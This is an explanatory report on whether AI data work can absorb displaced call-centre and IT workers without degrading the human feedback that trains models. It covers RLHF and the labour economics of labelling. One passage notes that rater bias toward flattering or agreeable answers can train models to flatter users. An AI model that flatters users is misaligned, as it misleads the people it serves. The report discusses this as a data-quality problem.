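# Can oversight and labelling work absorb displaced workers without degrading the feedback that trains AI?

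## What the work is and how human feedback is judged

Data work is paid work labelling data, rating the output of AI systems or moderating online content. Governments and industry bodies have proposed it for people who lose office and call-centre jobs to AI. AI developers use data workers' judgements to shape how their models behave. Can data work absorb the people who lose their jobs without making those judgements worse?

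In India's 2018 national AI strategy, the government think tank NITI Aayog suggested that data annotation could employ many of the workers who lose their jobs to automation. The Wire quotes the passage in an article on India's data workers. Even if there were plenty of these jobs, the effect on AI would depend on which tasks the new workers did, who organised the work, and what makes one label better than another.

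### Four kinds of task

Annotation, or labelling, means attaching a tag, rating or judgement to data so that a model can learn from it. Much of this work is done on images. For *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) observed it at the Kenyan and Ugandan centres of Sama, an outsourcing company that specialises in images and video. For a driverless-car project, a worker opens a frame from a street camera, draws a rectangle around each car, cyclist and pedestrian, and labels each one. Some clients want a tight outline instead of a rectangle, and others want the exact edges of every object in the scene. Three-dimensional laser scans are among the hardest material Sama trains people to label.

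A preference comparison is a label that records which of two model answers a rater judges better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a pair of answers that could be compared this way. A user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One answer briskly recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The rater marks the better answer, and nobody can look up whether that choice is correct.

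Content moderators decide whether posts, images or videos break a platform's rules. A moderator might open a user-reported post, find a threat against an ethnic group, check it against the platform's rule on incitement, and take it down. Researchers disagree about whether this is AI work. Muldoon and colleagues exclude social-media moderators whose decisions feed no AI system. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, count moderators as data workers, partly because platforms use their accumulated decisions to train automatic filters, so a moderator who removes a post may also be labelling it.

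In oversight work, people check, correct or approve what an AI system produces. A worker might listen to a recording and correct the transcript that speech-recognition software made of it. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, a study of platform workers, treats this "verification" as a separate function from preparing data. The corrected transcript can be used for further training, but not all oversight work is used this way. An insurance clerk who approves letters drafted by software is also doing oversight work, but unless her employer saves her corrections and trains on them, her mistakes affect the customer and not the model.

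### From the developer to the worker

AI developers rarely hire data workers directly and usually buy labels from a vendor, a company that supplies labelling or moderation labour. In Lambert's account of buying preference data, the buyer and vendor first agree on a long instruction document that covers priorities and corner cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The early batches serve partly to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot simply postpone the remaining work if it finds halfway through that data collected later would be more useful.

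Below the vendor, the supply chain splits, although one company can fill several positions in it. On a platform, workers are independent contractors who pick up tasks online, often from home. In business process outsourcing (BPO), a firm handles another firm's office tasks, often from another country, using supervised employees who work in an office. Muldoon and colleagues distinguish six arrangements by whether the workers are employees or a dispersed crowd, whether the supplier specialises in AI data, and whether it is part of the AI company.

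When the instructions do not cover a case, a quality analyst at a BPO can refer it to the client, who can revise the instructions or return a whole batch for correction. Clients of general-purpose platforms can refuse to pay for bad work but typically cannot send it back, and they have to do most of the quality control themselves.

The work went to India, the Philippines and Kenya partly because wages there are well below those in most clients' countries and the tasks can be sent over the internet at almost no cost. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from GIZ, the German government's development agency, attributes India's position to a mature outsourcing industry, widespread English and many graduates. Philippine firms expanded from call centres into annotation and moderation, helped by English and the country's post-colonial ties to the United States. Nairobi already had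 a cluster of outsourcing firms, and Pidoux and colleagues add that Kenyan policy has promoted outsourcing as a remedy for youth unemployment.

Data work and call-centre work are sometimes done by the same person as well as in the same places. Pidoux and colleagues, who worked with a union of African content moderators, mapped 17 firms that supply moderation and annotation, mostly to North American and European clients. The union's members reported that some firms describe the whole business as "call centre services". A worker at such a firm may have a contract as a customer service representative while annotating data, moderating content and answering customers. Moving that worker from a threatened job to data work might only mean changing their tasks within the same job. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who already does data work.

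### How a comparison trains a model

Of the four tasks, preference comparison most directly affects how chatbots behave. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would probably prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI carried out with a team of 40 contractors.

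The contractors first wrote example answers to users' requests, about 13,000 prompts in all, and the researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In the last step, optimisation, the language model answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labelled anything in this step, so the contractors' judgement affected it only through the reward model's predictions. A fault in their labels can therefore affect answers that no rater ever saw.

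A single comparison enters this process as a short record: the prompt, the two answers, and a mark for the one the rater chose. The reward model reads the prompt together with one answer and returns a number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

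P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model gives the sympathetic answer to the panicking speaker a score of 1.5 and the brisk one 0.5. The difference is 1, which gives the sympathetic answer a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores would leave the probability unchanged.

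Training then compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice, which is about 0.31 if she picked the sympathetic answer and about 1.31 if she picked the brisk one. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty. Picking the sympathetic answer widens the gap between the scores a little, while picking the brisk one pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard, because the model had given it a low probability. The adjustment is the same whether she picked the brisk answer after careful thought or clicked it by accident.

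Developers now have alternatives to parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers also train on problems whose answers software can verify, and on AI feedback, which is labels or ratings from an AI model instead of a person. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the situation for preference data as mixed. Academic studies find that AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

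### Measuring feedback quality

Feedback quality is how accurately and consistently labels measure what the developer wants them to measure. There are four common ways to estimate it.

The first is agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, warns that the raw percentage overstates reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the others. If two moderators each removed one post in ten at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, since both would keep 81% of posts and both would remove 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement, then dividing by the most that the raters could have gained over chance. If the moderators agree on 90% of posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect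 agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When nearly all items get the same label, however, kappa can be low even if raters almost always agree.

Agreement between raters does not establish accuracy, even after correction for chance. James points out that high agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, which they may do because the guidelines are crude or biased. Low agreement can result from ambiguous items or honest differences of opinion as well as from poor work.

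Check items, which have a known answer, come closer to measuring accuracy. The vendor mixes them into ordinary work and counts how many each rater gets right. They suit a street scene in which an expert has already outlined every pedestrian, but they suit preference comparisons much less well because two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses. A vendor can restrict its check items to pairs with an obvious winner, but then it learns little about how raters perform on close calls. Any error in the answer key also counts against the raters who got the item right.

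Liu and colleagues propose checking raters without an answer key by showing the same rater the same item twice. They model a careless label as a coin flip. Suppose a rater pays attention to 80% of items and, on those, repeats her choice 95% of the time. On the other 20%, she matches herself half the time. Her overall consistency is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%, compared with 95% for a rater who always pays attention and 50% for one who never does. The method costs little, and differences of taste between raters do not affect it. But it depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random, and a tired rater who saves effort by always choosing the longer answer will match herself every time.

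The remaining method is comparison with an expert, who relabels a sample of the work. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama used both its own quality analysts and audits by clients. For preference data, Liu and colleagues found that this method requires a surprisingly large number of expert labels. When most pairs are close calls, careful and careless raters match the expert at similar rates, so only a large sample can distinguish them. On three of the four preference data sets they examined, an inspector would need to relabel roughly 100 to 500 items per rater, even on optimistic assumptions. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that is between a tenth and a half of a week's output, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. It would then need a way to check the experts, and James notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while sharing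 the same blind spots.

### Random error and shared bias

Raters can agree completely and still choose wrong answers. Suppose a developer wants raters to pick the factually correct answer from each of ten pairs, and the correct answer is the longer one in six of them. Five raters who do not know the subject choose the longer answer every time. Their agreement is 100%, and kappa is 1 if the longer answer appears equally often on the left and on the right. Each rater would also make the same choices on a second pass. Yet four of the ten labels are wrong, and a majority vote corrects none of them.

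Another team might have five raters who are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them would agree on only 68% of items, which gives a kappa of about 0.36 if each of the two possible labels is correct equally often. But their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. A developer who compared the teams on agreement alone would choose the less accurate one.

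The second team's mistakes are random errors, which differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel out when the labels are averaged. Liu and colleagues model carelessness this way, as coin flips. If 73% of attentive raters prefer an answer and a fifth of all labels are coin flips, the answer still gets about 68% of the labels, so it keeps a smaller lead. The first team has a shared bias, meaning that many raters err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. How each type of error affects a model during training is a separate problem.

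Lambert lists several shared biases in preference data. Raters tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's beliefs. Length is fairly easy to detect and correct for during training, but flattery is harder because it reflects human weaknesses that developers may not think to mention in their instructions.

Whether a common leaning counts as bias depends on what the label is for. A preference for long answers is an error if raters are told to choose the correct answer. If they are told to choose the answer they like better, it is a true report of their taste, and the difficulty is whose taste the labels represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. They also tested the model with labellers who had produced none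 of the training data, and these labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original group did. This is some evidence that the model had not merely picked up the quirks of 40 people, but the test could not reveal a leaning that both groups shared. To find one, a developer needs a check from outside the group, such as independently verified facts or raters from a different background.

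## How many displaced workers the work could take

### The claim

The Wire quoted the executive summary of India's 2018 AI strategy, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, but the reasoning is in the chapter on skilling. To cope with shifts in the services industry, the strategy argues, the government should promote jobs that "may replace traditional IT-BPM sector jobs". IT-BPM, or information technology and business process management, covers software services, outsourced office work and call centres. The new jobs, such as image classification and speech transcription, should need fairly little expertise so that employers could hire at scale. The strategy suggests that Indian workers could do these tasks for foreign clients more cheaply than the clients' own staff, and that the government might encourage employers with tax holidays. The passage does not estimate how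 many jobs would result.

Its model employer was Samasource, now called Sama, whose African centres Muldoon and colleagues later visited. Samasource recruited people below the poverty line in Kenya, Uganda, Haiti and India, and had hired nearly 8,000 of them in ten years. This is evidence that annotation can give poor people a first office job, but weaker evidence that a redundant call-centre worker would want or get annotation work.

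In February 2026, after reports that women in rural India had suffered mental trauma from this kind of work, Rajesh Nambiar, president of the Indian IT trade body NASSCOM, conceded that there were "issues around conditions of the labour". But he said the larger story was employment "at an unprecedented scale" for people who otherwise could not have had a job (*AI’s positives outweigh human and climate impact*, 2026). Even if he is right, the 2018 strategy could still be wrong, because new entrants might fill every post while the people AI displaced stayed out of work.

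### Jobs at risk in India

The most cited forecast of losses is in NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, from October 2025. India had 7.5 to 8 million technology jobs in 2023, including those in other sectors. If the country does nothing, that number would fall to 6 million by 2031, and customer service jobs would fall from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million. In the optimistic scenario, technology jobs would rise to 10 million and customer service jobs to 3.1 million.

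The pessimistic scenario therefore means 1.5 to 2 million fewer technology jobs and 0.2 to 0.7 million fewer in customer service. It is unclear whether the two can be added. The foreword refers to "over 9 million technology and customer experience professionals", more than the technology count alone, which suggests two separate groups. Yet the introduction lists customer service as part of the technology services sector. If the groups are separate, the total loss is 1.7 to 2.7 million jobs. If technology includes customer service, it is 1.5 to 2 million. NITI Aayog's headline figure is the lowest of these, 1.5 million, and it is the fairest one for testing a claim that data work could replace the lost jobs.

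The scenarios differ mostly because of two assumptions. NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3% to 9% a year and the price clients pay per full-time worker to grow by 5% to 8%. Headcount is revenue divided by that price, so it shrinks when the price grows faster than revenue. Pairing the slowest revenue growth with the fastest price growth gives 1.03 / 1.08, a fall of about 4.6% a year. The opposite pairing gives 1.09 / 1.05, a rise of about 3.8%. Compounded over six years from 7.75 million workers, these rates give roughly 5.8 million and 9.7 million, close to the published figures. Nobody yet knows which pairing is right, and small changes in either rate change the projected headcount by hundreds of thousands.

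NITI Aayog wrote the roadmap with NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG, and used it to argue for a national AI training programme. All three had some reason to make both the risk and the potential gain look large. So far the industry has not shrunk. *AI era reshapes India tech, but growth endures* (Bizz Buzz, 2026) reports that, by NASSCOM's narrower count, the industry had 5.95 million direct employees in the financial year ending March 2026, a net gain of about 135,000, compared with 133,000 the year before.

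### The Philippines, and what a total can hide

Philippine outsourcing has also kept growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Most of them work in contact centres and related business services, where employment rose from 1.62 million to 1.68 million that year (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The trade association expected another 2.8% growth in 2026.

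In 2022 IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing association, aimed for an industry workforce of 2.5 million by 2028. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that IBPAP replaced that target in July 2026 with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million. The bottom of the range is below the 2025 workforce. Punongbayan warns against reading the cut as proof of an AI shock, because the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025. The top of the new range requires about 4% a year, close to actual growth in 2025, which Punongbayan puts at 3.7% and Ammachchi at 4.4%. IBPAP may partly have been correcting an unrealistic target.

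The revenue figures in Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) are more informative. In the slow scenario, revenue reaches $43.3 billion in 2028 while employment falls from 1.89 to 1.85 million. In the fast one, revenue reaches $50.5 billion with 2.14 million workers. Revenue per worker rises from about $21,300 in 2025 to $23,400 in the slow scenario and $23,600 in the fast one, so the scenarios differ mainly in how much clients buy. Without that gain in revenue per worker, the fast scenario would require 2.37 million people. The difference of 230,000 jobs would not show up as layoffs, because employers would never have created them. AI need not account for all of the gain, since higher prices and a shift to more expensive services also raise revenue per worker.

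Industry totals show only the net change in jobs. The 60,000 jobs that Philippine contact centres gained in 2025 could mean that employers hired 60,000 people and lost nobody, or hired 260,000 and lost 200,000. Even an accurate count of layoffs would combine those caused by AI with those that had other causes. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC, an American outsourcing company, put at least 1,500 Philippine call-centre workers on "floating status", which legally lets an employer suspend work for up to six months without formally ending employment. Former staff blamed a lost contract with the telecoms company Verizon, and it is unknown whether AI played any part. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also reduce hiring.

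AI can also raise output without reducing employment. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which customer support staff resolved 15% more problems per hour with AI assistance. An employer could then handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer staff, but would need as many staff as before if cheaper service attracted 15% more business. The broader research he reviews finds little mass displacement so far. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

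Weak hiring of beginners is a better early sign of displacement than layoffs. Punongbayan points to a Stanford study of American payroll data through June 2026, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, largely because employers hired fewer of them. The study describes the gap but does not attribute it to AI. In India, the software company TCS plans to hire about 25,000 new graduates in the 2027 financial year, down from 44,000 the year before, according to The Mainstream's *AI to boost India’s tech growth and hiring outlook despite short-term slowdown*. NASSCOM's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, attributed the industry's slower hiring partly to weak growth and partly to AI tools that let firms do the same work in fewer hours.

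Redundancy figures leave out graduates whom TCS would have hired in 2026 but did not hire in 2027, because of automation or perhaps the weak market. About 2 million Indians turn 18 each month, so even a modest fall in entry-level hiring leaves many people looking for other office work.

### How many data workers there are

Early in 2021, NASSCOM's *Data Annotation* put the number of Indian annotators at about 70,000, including part-time freelancers. It forecast that the market served from India could exceed $7 billion by 2030 and provide work for up to 1 million people. The staffing company TeamLease later estimated that there were 20,000 full-time annotators in India in 2024 and 50,000 Indian freelancers on international platforms, according to an Economic Times article cited by The Wire.

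The two totals are identical, but Indian annotation probably grew in the years when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, so the estimates probably cover different groups, or one of them is badly off. Other figures are also hard to reconcile. In mid-2026 one firm, Objectways, employed 2,600 people and had hired 300 of them in the previous month, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Its workforce would be 13% of TeamLease's full-time total, although a business directory lists more than 80 Indian annotation companies. The headline of ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* implies hundreds of thousands of jobs (a lakh is 100,000), while Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* refers to "thousands" of AI trainers in the country.

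Official statistics cannot settle how many displaced workers this work could take. India's labour force survey uses a 2015 list of occupations that has no separate entry for annotators. The nearest is the data entry clerk family, which The Wire shows also includes photocopier operators and people who run embossing machines. Confidentiality agreements make workers harder to find, and a freelancer registered on three platforms may be counted three times.

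There is even less data for Kenya and the Philippines. Samasource's 8,000 hires cover ten years and four countries, and the names of the 17 African suppliers that Pidoux and colleagues mapped don't show how many people those suppliers employ. A Philippine moderator whose employer reports all its staff as contact-centre workers would already be counted in the 1.68 million. The same data jobs might then be counted both as jobs at risk and as replacements for them.

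### What a million jobs would pay

NASSCOM's forecast of $7 billion in revenue and 1 million workers in 2030 works out to $7,000 per worker per year, or about $580 a month. Vendors have to cover managers, offices, software and profit from this, as well as annotators' pay. If half went to the annotators, they would get about $290 a month on average.

That is close to what the industry already paid when NASSCOM made the forecast. NASSCOM's *Data Annotation Landscape and Trends* (2021) says salaries for general annotation went up to $300 a month. Objectways paid $210 to $260 in 2026 for skilled entry-level work. Annotators in Noida told ThePrint they earned Rs 10,000 to Rs 15,000 a month, which is lower still. The average would hide wide differences, because the million includes part-timers. If the mix matched TeamLease's estimate, only about 290,000 would have full-time jobs.

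NASSCOM's forecast of $7 billion in revenue also looks high. NASSCOM valued the Indian market at about $250 million in the 2020 financial year, so reaching $7 billion would require growth of roughly 40% a year for a decade. The research firm 6Wresearch, cited by ThePrint, estimates that the market was worth $419 million in 2025 and will reach $603 million in 2032. At $7,000 per worker, $603 million would support about 86,000 people. Mint's *Meet Indian experts training AI models* (2025) gives a forecast of $5.46 billion by 2030 for AI data labelling worldwide, less than NASSCOM expects India alone to earn. The forecasters evidently disagree about what to count, but anyone planning for a million Indian annotators is relying on the highest figure available.

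If NASSCOM turned out to be right, India would gain about 930,000 annotation jobs over the 2021 figure. If all of them were full-time and went to displaced workers, they would replace 62% of the 1.5 million jobs in NITI Aayog's headline figure for job losses, or about a third of the 2.7 million at the top of the range.

### How much work one model creates

A rough calculation for preference comparisons gives a sense of the scale without relying on market forecasts. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. The labour such a dataset requires is

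work-years = comparisons × raters per comparison × minutes per rating / (60 × 1,800)

where 1,800 is the number of hours one full-time worker puts in each year. At an assumed six minutes each, with one rater per comparison, 1.4 million comparisons take 140,000 hours, or about 78 work-years. More demanding assumptions raise the number considerably.

| Minutes per rating | Raters per comparison | Hours | Work-years |
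|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 70,000 | 39 |
| 6 | 1 | 140,000 | 78 |
| 20 | 1 | 467,000 | 259 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,400,000 | 778 |
| 60 | 3 | 4,200,000 | 2,333 |

Developers would have to order about 19,000 datasets of this size every year to keep 1.5 million people in work at six minutes a comparison. Even if three raters each spent an hour on every comparison, developers would need more than 600 datasets a year. Preference comparison matters a great deal to how chatbots behave, but it provides very little employment. A developer could therefore pay its raters much more without greatly raising the industry's total labour costs, or replace them all without visibly affecting national employment.

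### Video, moderation and oversight

Other kinds of data work need many more people. A manager at Objectways told the New York Times that 200 workers can process 70 hours a day of video from robots at work or self-driving cars, but clients send 1,000. Keeping up would take about 2,860 workers, more than the company's entire staff. That is as many people as it would take to produce 37 preference datasets the size of Llama 2's every year. Even if each of the 80 or so Indian companies in the business directory received as much video as Objectways, which is surely an overestimate, they would need almost 230,000 workers, only 15% of 1.5 million.

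Moderation is also continuous, since people keep posting. Reliable headcounts are missing here too, but if a large platform received a million user reports a day and a moderator spent one minute on each, the platform would need about 3,400 full-time moderators. Several such platforms would employ tens of thousands of people. But many of these jobs already exist, and only additional ones would help workers displaced by AI.

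The number of workers that oversight could employ is harder to bound because it grows with the use of AI. Suppose an insurer's clerks spent ten minutes writing each letter. If software now writes the letters and a clerk checks each one in two minutes, one clerk can handle the volume that used to take five. The other four keep their jobs only if the insurer sends five times as many letters or finds them other work. Employers usually introduce such software because checking takes less time than doing the work, so oversight tends to absorb only part of the labour the software saves. NITI Aayog describes a similar outcome as one possible future for Indian IT firms, with far fewer junior staff and a new supervisory role for those who remain.

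India is very unlikely to support a labelling industry of 1.5 million workers on top of the industries in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere. At Objectways' salaries, wages alone would cost between $3.8 billion and $4.7 billion a year. That is 69% to 86% of the global labelling market in 2030, if the forecast in Mint is right. Much moderation and oversight work falls outside that market, so these figures don't set a limit on all data work.

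### Demand in 2025 and 2026

Demand for data work has continued to grow in places, but the tasks have changed, partly towards specialist work. Mint reported that by October 2025 some Indian companies were offering full-time clinical annotators Rs 150,000 to Rs 250,000 a month, at least ten times what the general annotators in Noida earned. These jobs could suit an underemployed doctor or nurse, but a former call-centre agent who handled hotel bookings would need years of training to qualify. General annotation takes about four weeks to learn, according to NASSCOM.

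Automatic checking and AI feedback let developers do more training without hiring proportionally more people. People may still write the mathematics and programming problems, but software grades the millions of attempts at them.

Robots are the main source of new routine work. Much of the video at Objectways comes from machines performing household chores, and the company has built a test kitchen, bathroom and bedroom where staff repeat tasks such as pouring water or folding towels. Other people film themselves at home. A 25-year-old housewife in Chennai straps a phone to her head to film herself slicing mangoes, and earns 250 rupees for an hour of video. In Bengaluru, a San Francisco staffing company pays market vendors to wear cameras while they work (Kava and Sigamany, 2026, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*). This work pays people whom the older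 outsourcing industry never employed. It does little for redundant office workers, because it doesn't use their office skills and most of the home recording is freelance.

It is uncertain how long annotation jobs will last. In 2018 NITI Aayog did not expect machines to replace human annotation in the near future, and eight years later firms such as Objectways are still hiring. But the Indian government has grown warier. S. Krishnan, who leads the country's information technology ministry, told the New York Times that India should avoid adding too many AI jobs that could disappear as back-office jobs had, and should look for higher-value work. Prasanto Roy, a former NASSCOM vice president, told ThePrint that annotation "is not perpetual employment". Demand for a single vendor's work can disappear much faster than demand across the market, as the 2026 layoffs at Sama showed.

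### Who gets the jobs

The annotators in recent reporting are mostly young, and several came to the work straight from education. Objectways' founder started the company in his home town partly to employ recent graduates. The staff the New York Times interviewed included two 25-year-olds, one with a master's degree in data analytics and one who had finished an engineering degree the year before. One of ThePrint's interviewees in Noida was 19 and had joined soon after leaving school. The articles don't describe any of the annotators as having lost a call-centre or back-office job to AI. Reporters chose these people, so they are not a representative sample. A survey that followed laid-off workers into their next jobs would be much better evidence.

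Geography may partly explain this. NASSCOM found in 2021 that more than 80% of employees at Indian annotation firms came from outside the largest cities, and Roy says the work is still moving to smaller ones, where people are more willing to take it. Call centres, by contrast, developed in big cities. Someone who loses a job in Bengaluru or Gurugram may be unable to live there on an annotator's salary, and firms in smaller cities have plenty of local applicants.

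Employers also have little reason to prefer experienced staff when training takes four weeks. NASSCOM reported that annotation firms looked for an ability to learn and asked only for basic schooling. The work is therefore as open to everybody else as it is to a displaced call-centre agent. Some of the graduates who take it may be displaced in the wider sense that the entry-level jobs they trained for no longer exist. They also have little bargaining power once hired. One annotator in Noida, who had studied economics at Delhi University, was earning Rs 17,000 a month after four years in the industry. He told ThePrint that the company could replace him at any time with a beginner on a lower salary.

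## What economic theory predicts about pay, speed and care

If thousands of former call-centre agents applied for annotation jobs, standard economics would predict lower pay. The effect on label quality is harder to predict. Badly paid workers might rush, or leave before they had learned the task. But vendors would also have more people to choose from, many of them well educated, so the labels might improve even as pay fell. Well-known models support both predictions about quality, and sometimes the same model produces either one, depending on its parameter values.

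### More applicants and few buyers

A reservation wage is the lowest wage a person will accept. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated it for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks. The median was $1.38 an hour, and around that wage a 1% rise in pay increased the number of people willing to work by about 0.43%. The estimates varied widely between workers. If they follow the paper's fitted log-normal curve, a quarter of workers would have accepted about 40 cents an hour.

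If clients need half of the people on such a platform, they have to pay the median wage of $1.38. If the number of workers doubles and the newcomers resemble the existing workers, clients need only a quarter of the total and can pay 40 cents. Pay would fall less if demand also grew, or if former call-centre agents refused to work for less than something closer to their old salaries.

Employers with wage-setting power can push pay down further. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer, which is the percentage of workers it gains by raising pay 1%. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose everyone. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated it at only about 0.1 on Mechanical Turk, using a large set of advertised tasks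 and five experiments that had randomised pay. An employer there could cut pay by 10% and lose about 1% of its workers. In the textbook model, an employer that uses its power fully pays

wage = value of the work × elasticity / (1 + elasticity)

An elasticity of 0.1 gives a wage of 9% of what the work is worth.

Employers can have this power even when none of them dominates the market. The model in Dube and colleagues' *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) has many employers, each with jobs that are worthless unless finished by a deadline. A limited number of workers see each job, and they take it if it pays more than their reservation wage, without waiting for a better offer. If more workers see each job, the employer can offer less and still meet the deadline. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) identifies three sources of wage-setting power: the difficulty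 of finding other jobs, differences in what workers want from a job, and concentration among employers. An annotator in a small Indian city with one labelling firm might face all three, especially if she needs work close to home.

Other estimates suggest that employers have much less power. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which brings together earlier meta-analyses, reports that one common method gives a median elasticity of around 14. At that level the wage would be 93% of the work's value. One explanation for the gap between methods is that employers have power that minimum wages, unions or ideas of fairness stop them from using. Freelance annotators have few such protections.

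Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that online workers can keep a substantial share of the gains even when job seekers far outnumber jobs. Clients have trouble searching through applicants, and workers differ enough that they don't all compete directly. This is more encouraging for clinical annotators than for people doing work that a beginner can learn in four weeks.

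### Paying by the item

Many platforms pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per completed item. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse the problem this creates when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. In the version of their model that best fits annotation, a worker has a limited willingness to concentrate and divides her attention between activities. If she earns 10 cents for finishing an item and nothing for rereading the instructions, she will shift her attention towards finishing.

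When the employer can count items exactly but cannot measure care, the best piece rate in the model is roughly

piece rate = value of one more item − (value of a unit of care × care lost per extra item)

Suppose one more label is worth 10 cents to the client, a unit of care is worth 15 cents, and each extra label reduces care by half a unit. The best piece rate is then 2.5 cents per label, and the rest of the worker's pay should come as a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if work done without care is worthless and nobody can measure care, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no piece rate.

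That result assumes that people do some work willingly and, up to a point, will divide their attention as the employer asks. This seems reasonable for someone comparing two essays in the morning, but less so for someone in her sixth hour of outlining cars. If she would work only for a piece rate, the client would get no work from her by paying a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that employers should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives in the first. A vendor might pay by the item for drawing boxes around cars, which an inspector can check, and pay salaries for preference comparisons. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully, so how much piece rates harm quality depends on the checks that go with them.

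### When haste stops paying

If a platform pays 10 cents an item, a careful rater who takes two minutes over each one completes 30 an hour and earns $3, while a hasty rater who takes 40 seconds completes 90 and earns $9. Both figures are upper limits, because platform workers also put in unpaid time. It made up about 34% of their total time in a 2022 study quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

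If L is the amount a hasty rater expects to lose per item because of check items, and a careful rater loses nothing, haste stops paying when

90 × (0.10 − L) = 3

L is then about 6.7 cents, or $6 an hour, which is two-thirds of the hasty rater's pay. If she loses less than that, she is still better off than the careful rater.

Whether check items can impose such a loss depends on the penalty. Suppose one item in 20 is a check, a hasty rater fails 40% of checks, and a careful rater fails 5%. The platform could apply several rules.

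| Penalty | Careful rater, per hour | Hasty rater, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| No pay for a failed check item | $2.99 | $8.82 |
| A $3.48 fine for each failed check | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| No pay for a batch of 100 with any failed check | $2.32 | $0.70 |
| No pay for a batch of 100 with two or more failed checks | $2.93 | $3.03 |

Withholding pay only for failed check items has almost no effect, because the hasty rater fails a check on just 2% of her items. The fine removes the advantage of haste, but it is larger than a careful rater's hourly earnings. Rejecting a whole batch for one failure makes haste unprofitable, but it also costs the careful rater almost a quarter of her pay. Forgiving one failure per batch fixes the problem for the careful rater but makes haste slightly profitable again.

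Heavy penalties also give the buyer an incentive to cheat. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) consider a worker who pays a deposit and loses it if her employer catches her slacking. She may be too poor to pay it, and the employer can gain by accusing her falsely and keeping the money. A client gains in the same way if it rejects a good batch of labels and uses them anyway. Concern for its reputation might restrain the client, but applicants often don't know an employer's record.

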